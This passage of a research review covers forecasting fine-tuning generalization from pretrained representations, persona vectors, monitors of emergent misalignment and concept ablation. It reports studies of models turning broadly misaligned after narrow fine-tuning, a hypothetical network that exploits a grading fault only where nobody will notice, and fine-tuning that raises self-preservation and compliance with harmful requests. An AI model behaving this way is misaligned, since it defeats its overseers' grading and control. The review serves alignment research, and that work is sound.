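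Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) describe a way to look for rival concepts that the experimenter has not listed, in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tune the network once and find the single pair of input and output directions that accounts for most of the change in each set of weights. They then fine-tune the original network again, preventing any change along those directions. In one experiment, ordinary fine-tuning on insecure code made a model with 32 billion weights give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The restricted fine-tuning removed this effect and kept 98% of the performance on the coding task.

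The method assumes that the rival pushes the weights the same way on every example, and more strongly than the target does, while the task itself is varied. Writing code is probably varied enough. Truth may not be, because it could also push the weights in much the same way on every example. The method might then remove the target, so someone still has to inspect what it finds.

Another approach is to train on many known rivals and hope that the benefit extends to unknown ones. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports some success with models that answer questions about images. After fine-tuning on a varied set of misleading correlations, mixed with ordinary examples, one model's accuracy on unseen correlations rose from 39% to 69%.

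Real training data also contains many rivals at once. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) finds that preference models rely too much on several features, including an answer's length and style. These models predict which of two answers people would choose, and they often supply the reward in fine-tuning. Five rivals and one target make 2⁶ = 64 cells instead of four, and few trainers could fill them all. Trainers can save effort by writing examples that count against several rivals together, such as a short, blunt answer that is true but sounds wrong. Even so, a network might follow some mixture of length, tone and plausibility that no test of a single rival would reveal.

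## Forecast generalization from the pretrained representation

Fine-tuning copies of a network to see what it learns takes a new set of runs for every concept and every candidate network. Forecasting the result from a measurement of the pretrained network would save a lot of compute. Experiments from late 2026 suggest that linear readability is a good forecast for ranking concepts within one network, but a poor one for choosing between networks.

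### New facts built on old ones

Mehri and Schütze start with a relation that a language model has already learned, such as which continent a place is in. They assign each continent an arbitrary animal, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia, and fine-tune the model on the animals for some of the places. The training text never mentions continents, and it presents the animals as emblems in an invented novel so that the model doesn't learn false geography. If the model learns that the emblem of Paris is a crab and then assigns a crab to Munich, which the fine-tuning data left out, it must have used something it had already learned about the two cities.

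They did this for 70 relations, such as the city where a company has its headquarters or the official language of a town's country, on 11 open models with 2 to 27 billion weights. They trained each model on every training fact 80 times, in four wordings, and by the end each model labelled all the training subjects correctly. Generalization is the model's accuracy on the subjects left out of training, tested with a fifth wording. A model that had only memorized the training facts would do no better than guessing on these subjects.

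Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how readable each original relation was. They recorded the activation at the last token of the subject's name, for example at "Paris" in "Paris is located in". They reduced it to its scores along the 16 directions in which the subjects' activations varied most, rescaled the scores to equal variance, and trained a linear probe to predict the continent. They chose the layer by nested cross-validation and did not use the subjects left out of fine-tuning. A relation's readability is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

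The reduction to 16 directions matters because some relations had only 25 training subjects, and an unrestricted probe can separate 25 points under any labeling. The reduction also makes the score depend partly on the size of a concept's signal. A relation scores well only if it accounts for a fair share of the differences between subjects, so a continent that the network encoded perfectly, but along a direction with very little variance, would look unreadable.

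Within each model, readability and generalization correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 across the 70 relations. The result hardly depended on the arbitrary choice of words or how they were assigned. On the smallest model, replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artifacts or events, gave correlations of 0.91 to 0.93, and new random assignments of animals gave 0.92 and 0.93.

### Recall and errors

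One might expect a model to build best on the facts it recalls best. Recall, the pretrained model's accuracy on the original question, did correlate with generalization, at 0.63 to 0.74. But models also tend to recall readable relations well, so some of this may be due to readability. A partial correlation separates the two. For readability P, generalization G and recall R, the correlation between P and G after controlling for R is

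(r_PG − r_PR · r_RG) / √((1 − r_PR²)(1 − r_RG²))

Suppose that generalization has a correlation of 0.90 with readability and 0.70 with recall, and that readability and recall have a correlation of 0.60 with each other. Controlling for recall lowers readability's correlation with generalization only from 0.90 to 0.84, while controlling for readability lowers recall's from 0.70 to 0.46. The measured partial correlations were similar, at 0.79 to 0.86 for readability and 0.40 to 0.58 for recall. Mehri and Schütze also controlled for the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in a large collection of pretraining text. With all four controls at once, readability still had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 with generalization.

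Recall may matter less because it can depend on cues in the prompt. A model that completes "Paris is located in" can use the last three words to retrieve the continent. A prompt about emblems has no such words, so the continent will probably help only if the activation at "Paris" already carries it. The study doesn't test this explanation.

The fine-tuned models' errors are more direct evidence because they allow subjects of the same relation to be compared. If a model assigns "zebra" to Munich, the mistake corresponds to placing Munich in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated 37,571 errors in this way and compared each with nine possible explanations, splitting the credit when several predicted the same wrong answer. The probe's top three answers for the subject received 21.5% of the credit, compared with 8.8% when each model's wrong answers were shuffled among its errors. The pretrained model's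 top three answers received 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The fine-tuned models therefore tend to make the probe's mistakes, although the probe's top answers leave most of the errors unexplained.

### What a correlation across relations cannot prove

This experiment did not vary a relation's readability, so something else could cause both readability and generalization. For example, pretraining text may describe European places similarly in many ways, from their food to their football leagues. This similarity could make the continent easy to read and also make a new label generalize from Paris to Munich. None of the four controls measures this similarity. As with the results of Lovering and colleagues, showing that readability causes generalization would require an experiment that makes a concept more readable before fine-tuning.

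The high correlation is also less surprising given how similar the two tasks are. Both the probe and the fine-tuned model have to learn from the training subjects which ones belong together, then extend the grouping to new subjects. Whether the category is named "Europe" or "crab" makes no difference to a classifier. The probe is in effect a small version of the fine-tuning, with the activations held fixed. The study shows that fine-tuning generalized much as a linear classifier on the old activations would, even though it could change every weight in the network.

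The experiment doesn't include a concept designed to compete with the original relation, so it shows which concepts a network can build on but not which of two competing concepts it would use. Each correlation compares relations within one model, so it doesn't show whether a model in which a concept is more readable is the better one to fine-tune.

### Networks that differ only in seed

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) compares 278 small networks that differ only in their pretraining seed. It uses an artificial world from *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026), where real cities appear only as numbers. The pretraining text states the results of seven geometric tasks, for example that the distance between city 6400 and city 8995 is 728. It doesn't give these cities' coordinates, so a network has to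 work out a map from the relations between them.

In the new fine-tuning task, the network was given four cities and had to state, to within 10 degrees, the angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. In every training question, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. Generalization is the accuracy on questions that mix the two groups. Answering these questions requires a single map of the world.

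The networks' final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, but their generalization scores ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Guessing scores 0.06, and always answering with the most common angle scores 0.10. Networks whose pretraining had never related the Americas to the rest of the world scored at most 0.20, so Yang and Park count only scores above 0.205 as generalization. 62 networks met that standard and 216 did not. Only 15 reached 0.30, the threshold for good generalization here.

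Pretraining loss was little help in finding the good networks. Its correlation with generalization was −0.41, and only 2 of the 15 good networks were among the 10% with the lowest loss. Yang and Park also compared 266 of the networks at the point in pretraining where each first reached the same loss, and generalization still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

The differences came mostly from pretraining. When they fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen networks ten times each, the pretraining seed accounted for about 74% of the variation in scores. They also recombined the starting weights and data orders of ten networks, and found that a network's score didn't predict how its starting weights would do with another data order, or how its data order would do with other starting weights. A trainer therefore can't reuse starting weights that did well once and expect them to do well with a different data order.

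### Supplying and copying a representation

To test whether these differences come from the representation, Yang and Park ran one experiment in which they added a vector to the network's activations wherever a city appeared, throughout pretraining and fine-tuning. A learned linear map calculated the vector from the city's true coordinates. Average generalization rose from 0.17 to 0.90. To check whether the vector helped merely by marking each city as a single thing, they also trained networks with the coordinates shuffled among the cities. These networks scored 0.17, the same as networks with no added vector. The correct geometry is therefore enough for good generalization, at least if the network has it from the start of pretraining.

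A trainer has no true coordinates for honesty, so a second experiment is closer to a realistic case. It copies the representation of a good network, the teacher, into a poor one, a procedure known as representation distillation. The poor network first continues its pretraining on ordinary text with an added penalty,

‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²

where h₅ is the activation after the fifth of six layers for input x, and θ stands for a network's weights. The penalty pulls the poor network's activations towards the teacher's. It then stays on during fine-tuning.

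For comparison, Yang and Park copied the teacher's behaviour, training the poor network to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. They also left out parts of the procedure in turn. These are the generalization scores for two poor networks:

| Treatment | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Copy the teacher's behaviour, then fine-tune | 0.07 | 0.07 |
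| Copy the representation, then fine-tune without the penalty | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Copy the representation and keep the penalty during fine-tuning | 0.28 | 0.27 |

Copying the behaviour failed even though it brought the two networks' probabilities closer together. So two networks can assign very similar probabilities to the pretraining text and still differ in what they can learn next.

The third row makes the result harder to interpret than the paper's title suggests. Ordinary fine-tuning lost most or all of the benefit of copying the teacher's representation, and the large gain appeared only when the teacher's activations also guided the fine-tuning. If the representation at the end of pretraining determined what fine-tuning achieves, copying it should have been enough. The copy may have been too imperfect to survive fine-tuning. The score of 0.28 is also well below the 0.90 from true coordinates,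 though the networks that scored 0.90 used a different version of the setup. The quality of the teacher clearly matters, however. When Yang and Park copied 274 different teachers into one poor network, its scores correlated at 0.70 with the teachers' scores.

Copying a representation can produce generalization where fine-tuning fails. In the networks whose pretraining never related the two groups of cities, fine-tuning on the missing relations did not produce generalization in any of 25 runs. Copying the representation from a network with ordinary pretraining raised generalization in one of these networks to 0.32. If pretraining leaves two domains unconnected, a trainer may not be able to connect them by adding examples afterwards.

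The copying result also holds in real but small language models. Yang and Park used the ten public seeds of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M from van der Wal and colleagues. They fine-tuned the models on text about 400 invented people. The text gives the city each person lives in and the country each city is in. For 240 of the people, it also includes a question and answer about which country they live in. Yang and Park tested the models on this question for the other 160, so the models had to combine two facts they learned separately.

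Accuracy ranged from 0.21 to 0.32 across seeds of the 160M model and from 0.30 to 0.54 across seeds of the 410M model. Copying a strong seed's representation into the weakest 160M seed near the end of the network raised the weak seed's score from 0.22 to 0.40. A control that pulled the weak seed's activations towards their own pretrained values raised it only to 0.26. In the 410M model, which has 24 layers, copying at layers 20 and 22 beat the same control in 22 of 24 settings. In earlier layers, the strong seed's representation added little or nothing.

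In the larger experiment, one of the two 410M teachers had scored only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, at the bottom of the range. Yang and Park chose it because it did well when they limited how fast its activations could change. Evidently, a model with a good representation can still score poorly after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why familiar data hides the difference

It can also make a bad one look good if the trainer tests only on familiar data. In the city experiment, the median network answered 89% of new questions correctly when all four cities came from one group, but many of the networks that did well on these questions failed on questions that mixed groups.

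For example, suppose a network has an accurate map of the Americas and an accurate map of everywhere else, but one is rotated 90 degrees relative to the other. The network gets the angle between two lines in the Americas right, because both lines are rotated together, but is off by 90 degrees when one line is in the Americas and the other is in Europe. The training data contains no such pair, so training can't correct the fault, and a test with more questions like those in training can't reveal it. The network's representation of honesty could have a similar fault, since truth probes that worked on plain facts were hardly better than guessing on sycophantic lies.

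Fine-tuning can also produce a high score on familiar data by rebuilding the representation. Yang and Park found that networks whose weights changed more tended to generalize worse, with a correlation of −0.40. They suggest that gradient descent reshapes the representation even when the task doesn't require it, and that a good representation is one that lets the network learn the task without much reshaping.

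To test this, they fine-tuned all 278 networks again with a penalty for moving the layer-five activations away from their recent values, so the activations could change only slowly. Accuracy on familiar questions now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and the poor networks mostly failed to learn the task. The correlation between accuracy on familiar questions and generalization rose modestly, from 0.51 to 0.67, but familiar data became much more useful as a warning. Accuracy on familiar questions now identified the networks that generalize with an AUROC of 0.95.

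A trainer could use this test without any examples of the unfamiliar case. If a network learns to give honest answers only when its representation is free to change, the representation probably didn't already contain the needed concept in a usable form. This inference is tentative because the evidence comes from one artificial task, in which the cities never move and so the representation doesn't need to change. On a task that does require new features, penalizing changes to the representation would make a good network fail.

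Keeping a network too close to its pretrained state harms performance. When Yang and Park used a penalty to hold the activations near their pretrained values throughout, strong versions of it lowered the scores of two good networks. *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in networks that model atoms. Ordinary fine-tuning shifted their representations by 6.54 for unfamiliar data and 3.75 for familiar data, measured as a distance between distributions. A method that trained on several tasks together cut these shifts to 1.97 and 1.49 and generalized better. Freezing the pretrained network completely led to poor performance even on familiar data.

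### Ranking concepts and ranking networks

Yang and Park tried to forecast each network's result without fine-tuning it. Summaries of the representation's geometry, including how well a linear probe could read the cities' coordinates, had correlations of at most 0.16 with generalization. Yang and Park also ran questions from the new task through each pretrained network and fitted a linear regression from the activation at the equals sign, where the answer would begin, to the correct angle. The regression's accuracy had a higher correlation with generalization, 0.32.

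The 10% of networks with the best answer probes included 7 of the 15 good ones, while the 10% with the lowest pretraining loss included 2. Selecting by answer probe is much better than chance, but a trainer who relied on it would have missed 8 good networks and fine-tuned 20 that weren't good. With so few good networks, the advantage over pretraining loss is statistically uncertain.

Like the probe for continents, this answer probe learns the fine-tuning task, or its equivalent, from fixed activations. Yet the correlation is about 0.9 across relations in one network but 0.32 across networks on one task.

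Part of the gap probably comes from how much the things being ranked differ. Suppose that generalization equals readability plus the effect of unrelated factors, which has a standard deviation of 0.10. Relations in one network range from nearly unreadable to almost perfectly readable, so let their readability have a standard deviation of 0.20. The correlation is then

0.20 / √(0.20² + 0.10²) = 0.89

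Networks with the same data and architecture may differ much less in how readable a given concept is. If the standard deviation of readability is 0.03, the correlation falls to 0.03 / √(0.03² + 0.10²) = 0.29. Readability has the same effect on generalization in both cases, but in the second, other factors account for most of the variation.

The forecast is also less accurate because ordinary fine-tuning changes the activations, while the probe leaves them fixed. When Yang and Park limited how fast the activations could change, the correlation between the answer probe and generalization doubled to 0.64.

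Even so, small differences in readability can't fully explain why generalization varied sevenfold between seeds. The copying experiments suggest that much of this variation comes from the representation, so the networks must differ in some important property that these probes don't capture. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) suggests one possibility. A probe can be accurate because the concept dominates the activations, or because the concept lies along a straight line inside a much larger curved structure that the probe doesn't detect. The probe's score is the same in either case, but the curved structure affects how the network handles unfamiliar data. In Park's experiments, networks trained on different single tasks arranged the cities in threads, sheets or scattered clusters, and a linear probe could recover the coordinates from most of them. Yang and Park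 acknowledge that they don't know which property of the representation matters.

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) had similar trouble ranking networks in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, which tested ways to predict which of two language models of the same size would do better after fine-tuning. They compared 50 versions of a model with 1 billion weights, which differed in their data or training objective. Choosing the model that better predicted ordinary text was right for only 33 to 38% of pairs, worse than chance. One likely reason is that some versions had been trained to fill in gaps instead of predicting the next token. The best single measure for each kind of task was right for 70 to 77% of pairs. The best predictors were right about 50% of the time for the pairs whose results were closest and about 90% for those whose results were furthest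 apart. This fits the idea that ranking is hard mainly when the candidates are alike.

A measure can also seem to rank networks well by tracking something obvious, such as their size. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) examined scores that researchers use to choose among pretrained image networks. On the usual set of 11 networks, the best score had an average rank correlation of 0.57 with fine-tuning results. A fixed ranking based mostly on network size, which ignored the task, reached 0.91. After they removed the larger versions of the networks, every score's correlation fell below 0.6 on most of the datasets.

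For language models, even a direct test of a skill can fail to predict which network will be best at it later. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained networks on nine mixtures of data and tested each network before and after fine-tuning. For models with 1 billion weights, the correlation between the two scores averaged 0.59 over 20 tests. For smaller models it averaged 0.49, and on two tests it was about −0.3, meaning that networks that did better before fine-tuning tended to do worse afterward. Nine networks are very few for a correlation, so some of the differences between tests are surely due to chance.

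A trainer with one network and several possible target concepts can therefore use probes to decide which concept to try first. With several candidate networks, it is safer to use probes only to discard the least promising. Zeng and colleagues did this with a classifier that combined five measures, and the best network was always among the seven or eight it ranked highest. A short trial of the real fine-tuning can then separate the rest. In the city experiment, every pretrained network was at chance on the new task, but accuracy after the first 4% of fine-tuning ranked the networks roughly correctly.

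## From representing a concept to acting on it

Most of the experiments so far concern facts, grammar and artificial tasks, while alignment training is meant to shape traits, values and goals. The results may not carry over, because a network that recognizes honest answers may have no tendency to give them.

### Shared concepts, opposite goals

The main objection to relying on natural concepts for alignment is that an AI could share all our concepts and still have goals that conflict with ours. Two chess players, for example, can share the same concepts of the game, such as material advantage and king safety, and want opposite outcomes.

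Suppose two networks calculate how much each move would favour White. One plays White and picks the move with the highest score, while the other plays Black and picks the lowest. A linear probe for the score would work equally well in both, even on unfamiliar positions, and a sparse autoencoder might find the same feature in each. Of the five tests, only an intervention would distinguish them. If a researcher raises one move's score, the network playing White becomes more likely to play that move and the one playing Black less likely. A researcher who intervenes on honesty should therefore record which way the behaviour changes as well as how much.

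Training can usually correct a simple reversal, because a reversed network would do badly on every example. The objection is more serious when a network can use its understanding of people against them. Suppose exploiting a fault in the grading software earns a high reward unless a person notices. A network with a good concept of what people dislike can learn to exploit the fault only where nobody will see. Training then rewards the network for acting on a different concept, something like "what people won't catch", which is easier to learn with a better understanding of people.

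Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, concedes that a network can know what honesty means without being motivated by it. But he thinks concepts a network learns early are more likely to structure its motivations. Natural selection could not make our ancestors aim directly at inclusive genetic fitness (roughly, success in passing on one's genes), because they had no such concept. A language model, by contrast, learns what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean before anyone trains it to be honest or helpful.

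If that reply is right, the network should have concepts of traits before fine-tuning, fine-tuning should move its activations along those concepts, and blocking them should change what it learns. Researchers have tested all three predictions, though mostly for bad traits.

### Extracting a direction for a trait

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) developed a widely used method in *Persona Vectors*. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how it works. The researcher writes system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) that ask the model to show a trait such as sycophancy, and others that ask for the opposite. The model answers the same questions under both. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and the researcher discards answers that fail either check. The persona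 vector at a given layer is

v = (mean activation over answers that show the trait) − (mean activation over answers that show the opposite)

Chen and colleagues used these vectors to steer models, monitor fine-tuning and filter training data. To monitor fine-tuning, a trainer compares the average score along v before and after it. To filter training data, the trainer calculates the same score for the answers in the data. If those answers score much higher than the ones the model would have given, fine-tuning on them will probably strengthen the trait.

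The method uses the difference between two averages instead of a trained probe, which seems sensible if the aim is to change behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker compared a range of directions for truthfulness and sentiment, and in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for probing was not the best for steering. The best steering directions were consistently closer to the difference between averages. For personality, *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a similar finding by Frising and Balcells, whose linear directions for the Big Five traits worked well as probes but less well for steering.

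### Traits that form early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. A model that has only been pretrained doesn't reliably follow system prompts, so they described a character called Alex and had the model continue texts about what Alex would do.

Working vectors could be extracted after only 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model's text was too incoherent to use or didn't show the traits. Traits developed at different rates. Evil reached full strength by about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely appeared by the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they still steered the finished chat model.

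Post-training weakened some of these effects. Fine-tuning on worked examples made the model harder to steer towards impoliteness, and training on preferences between answers made it harder to steer towards evil and sycophancy. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining forms the traits and post-training only strengthens or weakens them.

The study is good evidence that the concepts exist before fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning works by adjusting them, because steering can succeed even if post-training changed behaviour in some other way. The effects of steering are also modest. In one test on a model without chat training, the vector for evil raised the average evil score from 1.5 to 12.7 out of 100. If the chess objection is right, we would also expect a concept of evil to survive training against evil, since a network can keep a concept regardless of how it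 uses it. The results mostly held for a second model, Apertus-8B, but vectors for evil taken from before it had trained on 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its chat version.

### Watching traits move during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether movement along trait directions reveals it.

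They took four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights and extracted directions for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence before any fine-tuning. Every ten steps of fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the network and measured how far the average activation had moved along each direction. A statistical model, fitted on other fine-tuning runs, used these seven numbers to estimate the share of misaligned answers, and they counted a checkpoint as dangerous if the true share was above 6%. The table compares this with monitors that used other information:

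| What the monitor used | Statistical model | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven trait directions | Linear | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| One persona vector for evil | Linear | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% |

So a single persona vector catches nearly all the dangerous checkpoints but raises many false alarms. The advantage of the seven directions depends on the random forest, which can pick up nonlinear patterns. With a linear model, they missed more dangerous checkpoints than the persona vector did. The choice of traits also matters. With a random forest, seven directions for unrelated qualities such as formality and humour missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%.

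This supports the prediction that fine-tuning moves a network along trait directions it already has, but it doesn't show that a trainer can forecast the result. Across 24 dangerous runs, the alarm came before the misaligned behaviour four times, at the same checkpoint 16 times and afterwards four times. Harmless fine-tuning can also cause a lot of movement. When Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on safe answers to questions about extreme sports, it moved 72% as far as it did with dangerous answers, yet hardly any of its answers were misaligned.

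### Forecasting which traits will change

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tried to forecast changes in advance. They fine-tuned three models on 50 examples of one trait at a time, for 24 traits, and measured the effect on all the other traits. These are the rank correlations between several forecasts and the actual changes:

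| Forecast based on | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other models | 0.71 |
| Asking the model for the trait in a system prompt | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning on other traits | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's best prediction | 0.35 |
| How the traits go together in people | 0.32 |
| The model's own prediction | 0.24 |

A system prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so its effects can come only from what the network has already learned. Its effects predict those of fine-tuning moderately well, which is some evidence that fine-tuning also draws on what the network has already learned. But the average effect of fine-tuning on other traits was an equally good predictor, even though it ignores which trait the examples show. In Qwen3.5-9B, this average effect mostly moved the model back towards its pretrained version. Fine-tuning on almost anything seems to partly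 undo earlier post-training, which also fits the idea that pretrained traits persist through post-training.

Some side effects would worry a trainer. Fine-tuning for cooperation increased compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 standard deviations, and fine-tuning a model to claim sentience increased self-preservation by 1.10. Perhaps these models' concept of cooperation includes doing whatever anyone asks. If so, a trainer could select a concept the network already has and still find that it covers more than they intended. The training examples may also have shown several traits at once, and Hunter and colleagues ran each combination only once.

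Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied what determines how far misalignment spreads. They fine-tuned models on harmful answers for one topic and one task, such as giving medical advice or summarizing financial text. The harm spread more to prompts with the same task than to prompts with the same topic. In a small network trained on artificial data, they also found that changes spread more widely from tasks the network had already learned well, as one would expect if training builds on existing structure. But this comparison covers only six tasks, and "misaligned" in this network meant switching between two equally valid answers, so the experiment tests how a change spreads, not whether a network acquires goals.

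### Blocking a concept during training

Preventing training from using a concept tests the reply to the chess objection more directly. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang et al., 2025) does this by identifying directions for an unwanted concept and removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning. While the score along a direction is fixed at zero, relying on it can't reduce the network's errors, so gradient descent has to fit the data another way.

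Gilligan-Lee and colleagues give the results for fine-tuning on insecure code. The code score is how often the model wrote vulnerable code when tested on the task, which was 39.9% before fine-tuning:

| Method | Misaligned answers to unrelated questions | Code score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Remove chosen principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Remove chosen sparse-autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |

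The blocked models kept 83% and 88% of the gain on the coding task, so weaker learning probably doesn't explain all of the drop in misalignment. Ordinary fine-tuning must have been using something along the blocked directions. This is the best evidence that training reuses existing concepts, because misalignment fell when the researchers changed which concepts were available.

A block can also become less effective with more training. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tried a variant that prevents the weights from changing along a labelled direction for misalignment. After one pass through the data, 0.6% of answers were misaligned, but after two passes 3.3% were. They think the network found other directions in which to encode the same persona.

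A trainer could use the method to test a target concept as well as to suppress a rival one. Suppose they fine-tune one copy of a model for honesty normally, and another with the honesty direction blocked. If both copies end up equally honest in new situations, training wasn't relying on that direction, however well a probe could read it.

### A distinction that training ignored

A network can also represent the right distinction but fail to use it. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion weights on acceptable answers from one context, then tested them in a context where the same behaviour would be wrong. For example, the training data recommended choosing animals by sex for breeding, and the test questions were about equal treatment of men and women. The share of misaligned answers rose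 from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Training on cases where it is right to keep or share data, such as research data, raised misalignment on privacy questions from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

Models of this size can surely tell a question about cattle from one about job applicants. But although every answer in the training data is acceptable, the data fits both "select by sex when breeding animals" and "select by sex", and nothing in it penalizes the broader rule. Adding up to 4,000 general safety examples did not reliably help with privacy, but adding 50 good answers to privacy questions, about 5% of the total, reduced misalignment to roughly its original level.

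Bakman and colleagues trace the problem to the original models' activations. Activations for a training question and a test question were almost as similar as activations for two training questions, and fine-tuning shifted both kinds similarly. To test whether this similarity was a cause, they subtracted a multiple of the test questions' average activation from the training questions' activations during fine-tuning. Misalignment fell substantially in most cases. But the models also learned the training answers less well, which may explain part of the drop in misalignment. Their average loss fell from 3.99 to 1.32, compared with 0.94 without the subtraction.

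The test questions were deliberately similar in structure to the training questions, so the rates don't measure how common the problem is in practice. A smaller version of the problem also appeared with examples from Dolly, an existing instruction dataset. A probe for whether a question concerns people or animals would probably have been nearly perfect here, but it would not have revealed the problem. The overall similarity of the two contexts may be a better predictor of what fine-tuning will transfer between them.

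### Honesty, instructions, correction and wellbeing

The evidence is uneven across the concepts that alignment researchers most often want to train towards.

Researchers have run most of the tests for honesty, but often on truth instead. Honesty depends on whether speakers say what they believe, not on whether their statements are true, and truth probes often fail on lies. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work steered honesty, harmlessness and refusal along single directions, though how well steering works may depend more on the source dataset than on the model. In every model Nghiem and colleagues studied, the directions for desirable traits were positively correlated, so a direction for honesty may partly encode being a well-behaved assistant. Prompts that describe an honest but rude and unhelpful person would help separate the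 two. None of the studies above fine-tuned a network on data that fits both honesty and seeming honest to a grader, to see which it learned.

There is even less evidence for instruction-following, although Carlsmith regards AI that safely follows instructions as roughly the right goal. The closest result above is the direction for helpfulness, which doesn't distinguish following an instruction from giving users what they seem to want. A test could use a prompt in which someone who is clearly proud of a poem asks for its three worst lines. A model that follows the instruction would list them, while a model that gives the user what they seem to want would say the poem has no bad lines.

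Carlsmith points out that people use "corrigible" both for any AI that is safe despite having imperfect values and for one that accepts being shut down or modified. Only the second meaning is specific enough for labelling examples. Nghiem and colleagues found a direction for corrigibility in each of their models and confirmed that it could steer behaviour. Their monitor made the same decisions using only honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility as it did using all seven traits. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) studies how a very small model responds to being shut down. According to the paper, a direction for refusing harmful requests, which other researchers found in 13 chat models, need not control choices about shutdown. An obvious next step is to fit a probe on examples about shutdown and test it on examples about retraining or cancelled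 tasks.

Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023) reported an early result on human wellbeing in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*. They used pairs of short scenarios, such as a new toothbrush with soft bristles and one that hurts the gums, and asked which was more pleasant. They ran each pair through a model in both orders, subtracted one activation from the other, and found the direction along which these differences varied most. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, that single direction picked the more pleasant scenario 73.7% of the time, compared with 74.6% for BERT-large fine-tuned on the whole training set.

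The study used labels only to decide which end of the direction meant "more pleasant". This illustrates the chess objection, because the direction alone doesn't determine which end to aim for. Pleasantness in one or two sentences is a small part of wellbeing, and another feature, such as cheerful wording, could explain many of the correct answers. The study did not intervene on the direction or test how further training would use it.

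### Concepts that depend on who is judging

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of optimism about alignment, argues in a comment on *My AI model delta compared to Yudkowsky* that corrigibility and human values may be harder to learn than facts, because where we draw their boundaries depends on facts about ourselves that we tend to mistake for facts about the world. An AI that predicts the physical world will probably have a concept of electrons, since electrons exist in the environment. He thinks corrigibility and values are more like the concept "easy to understand", which depends on the mind that has to do the understanding. An AI that experiences nothing like effort might divide problems up quite differently.

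The usual reply is that anything that predicts people has to represent those facts too. To predict which mistakes students will make on a maths problem, it helps to know the right answer. Similarly, a model that predicts what people write about their values will do better if it represents what they are trying to describe. The reply is strongest for language models, which learn by predicting human text. But it doesn't answer the objection from motivation, since a model can represent human values accurately and use them only to make predictions.

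*My AI model delta compared to Yudkowsky* takes the intermediate position that an AI may well need the concept "easy for a human to understand" to predict people, but would probably not use it internally as a person does. A language model, for example, could have a concept of accepting correction that it applies to characters in a story but does not use when a user corrects the model itself.

The persona vectors offer some evidence against such a sharp separation. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from third-person texts about a character called Alex, and the same vectors changed how the chat model answered users. So for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness, the representations the network uses to describe others overlap with those that can drive its own behaviour. That may not hold for corrigibility, because pretraining text surely contains far more about people accepting correction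 than about AI systems doing so. A researcher could check by fitting a probe on stories in which employees accept or resist correction, then applying it to conversations in which a user corrects the model.

How closely the network's concept must match ours depends on what the trainer is building. Carlsmith accepts that an AI trusted to shape the future without further correction would need almost exactly the right values, since extreme optimization could turn a small error into a disaster. An AI that follows instructions and rejects chances to go rogue has to behave safely only on the inputs it receives, so its concepts can differ more from ours. But strange concepts make the AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict, so a trainer who settles for corrigibility still has to find out which situations the network's concept of corrigibility covers.
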